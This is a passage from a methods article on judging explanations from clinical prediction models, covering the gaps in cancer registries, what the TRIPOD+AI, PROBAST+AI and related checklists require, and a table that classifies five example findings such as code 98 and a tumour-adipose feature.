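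Kumar and colleagues did not find the registry more dependable for any type of cancer, treatment or trial. It has no laboratory results or scores for how well patients cope with daily life, both of which influence who gets treatment. These gaps matter less for prognosis, but they mean that a registry can't show whether examining more patients' nodes would save lives.

### What reporting standards ask about explanations

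TRIPOD+AI is the main standard for reporting clinical prediction models. It has 27 items, and none requires researchers to report how they produced or tested an explanation. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* cites items 12e and 14 as requiring transparent explanation and fairness evaluation. Item 14 does concern fairness, but item 12e covers measures of predictive performance.

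Other TRIPOD+AI items would still help readers judge an explanation. Under these items, researchers should describe how they cleaned and transformed the data, why they chose the initial inputs, what every category means and why they left patients out. The expanded checklist also covers tests of model stability and includes a warning against interpretations that go beyond the findings. Following these items would have made the treatment of code 98 easier to spot. But Collins and colleagues present TRIPOD+AI as a minimum for reporting, not a way to judge quality, so researchers can follow every item and still draw the wrong conclusion.

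Moons and colleagues designed PROBAST+AI to judge quality. Its 34 main questions cover topics such as the handling of categories and incomplete follow-up, but none is about explanations.

Some other checklists do cover explanation methods. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* applied CLAIM, a checklist for medical imaging, to studies of a dental disease and found that only one study reported an explanation method. *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (not agency policy), assesses whether explanations are consistent, plausible, faithful to the model and useful. An explanation could meet all four criteria and still describe an artefact, because none tests the finding in patients.

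### Five findings put through the procedure

| Finding | Raw data | Already known? | Stable? | Adds to known factors? | Independent data | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Sound, but the outcome rule may inflate its effect | Yes | Yes, across many models | It is one of them | Many datasets | Known factor |
| Code 98 | A code in a column of counts | Yes, as unexamined nodes | Not tested | Not tested | None for the stage pattern | Known factor, with an untested claim about stage |
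| Rare subtypes | Separate diseases behind the codes | Yes | Not tested | Probably, if the simple model omits tumour type | Yes, for stromal tumours | Known factors |
| Tumour-adipose feature | A pattern that people can recognise | Partly, as an irregular tumour edge | Yes, pathologists also found a close match by eye | Yes, beyond stage and grade | 258 patients, plus eight groups for SARIFA | New signal |
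| DNA fragment length | Sample handling could affect it | Apparently not for Alzheimer's | Yes, when resampling the training data | Too uncertain to say | 25 people | Candidate signal |

One finding can contain claims from different classes, as age and code 98 show. Age is a known factor, but part of its measured importance may be an artefact. Code 98 marks unexamined nodes, which are a known sign of a worse outlook, but the claim that they matter only in regional disease still has to go through steps 3 to 5.
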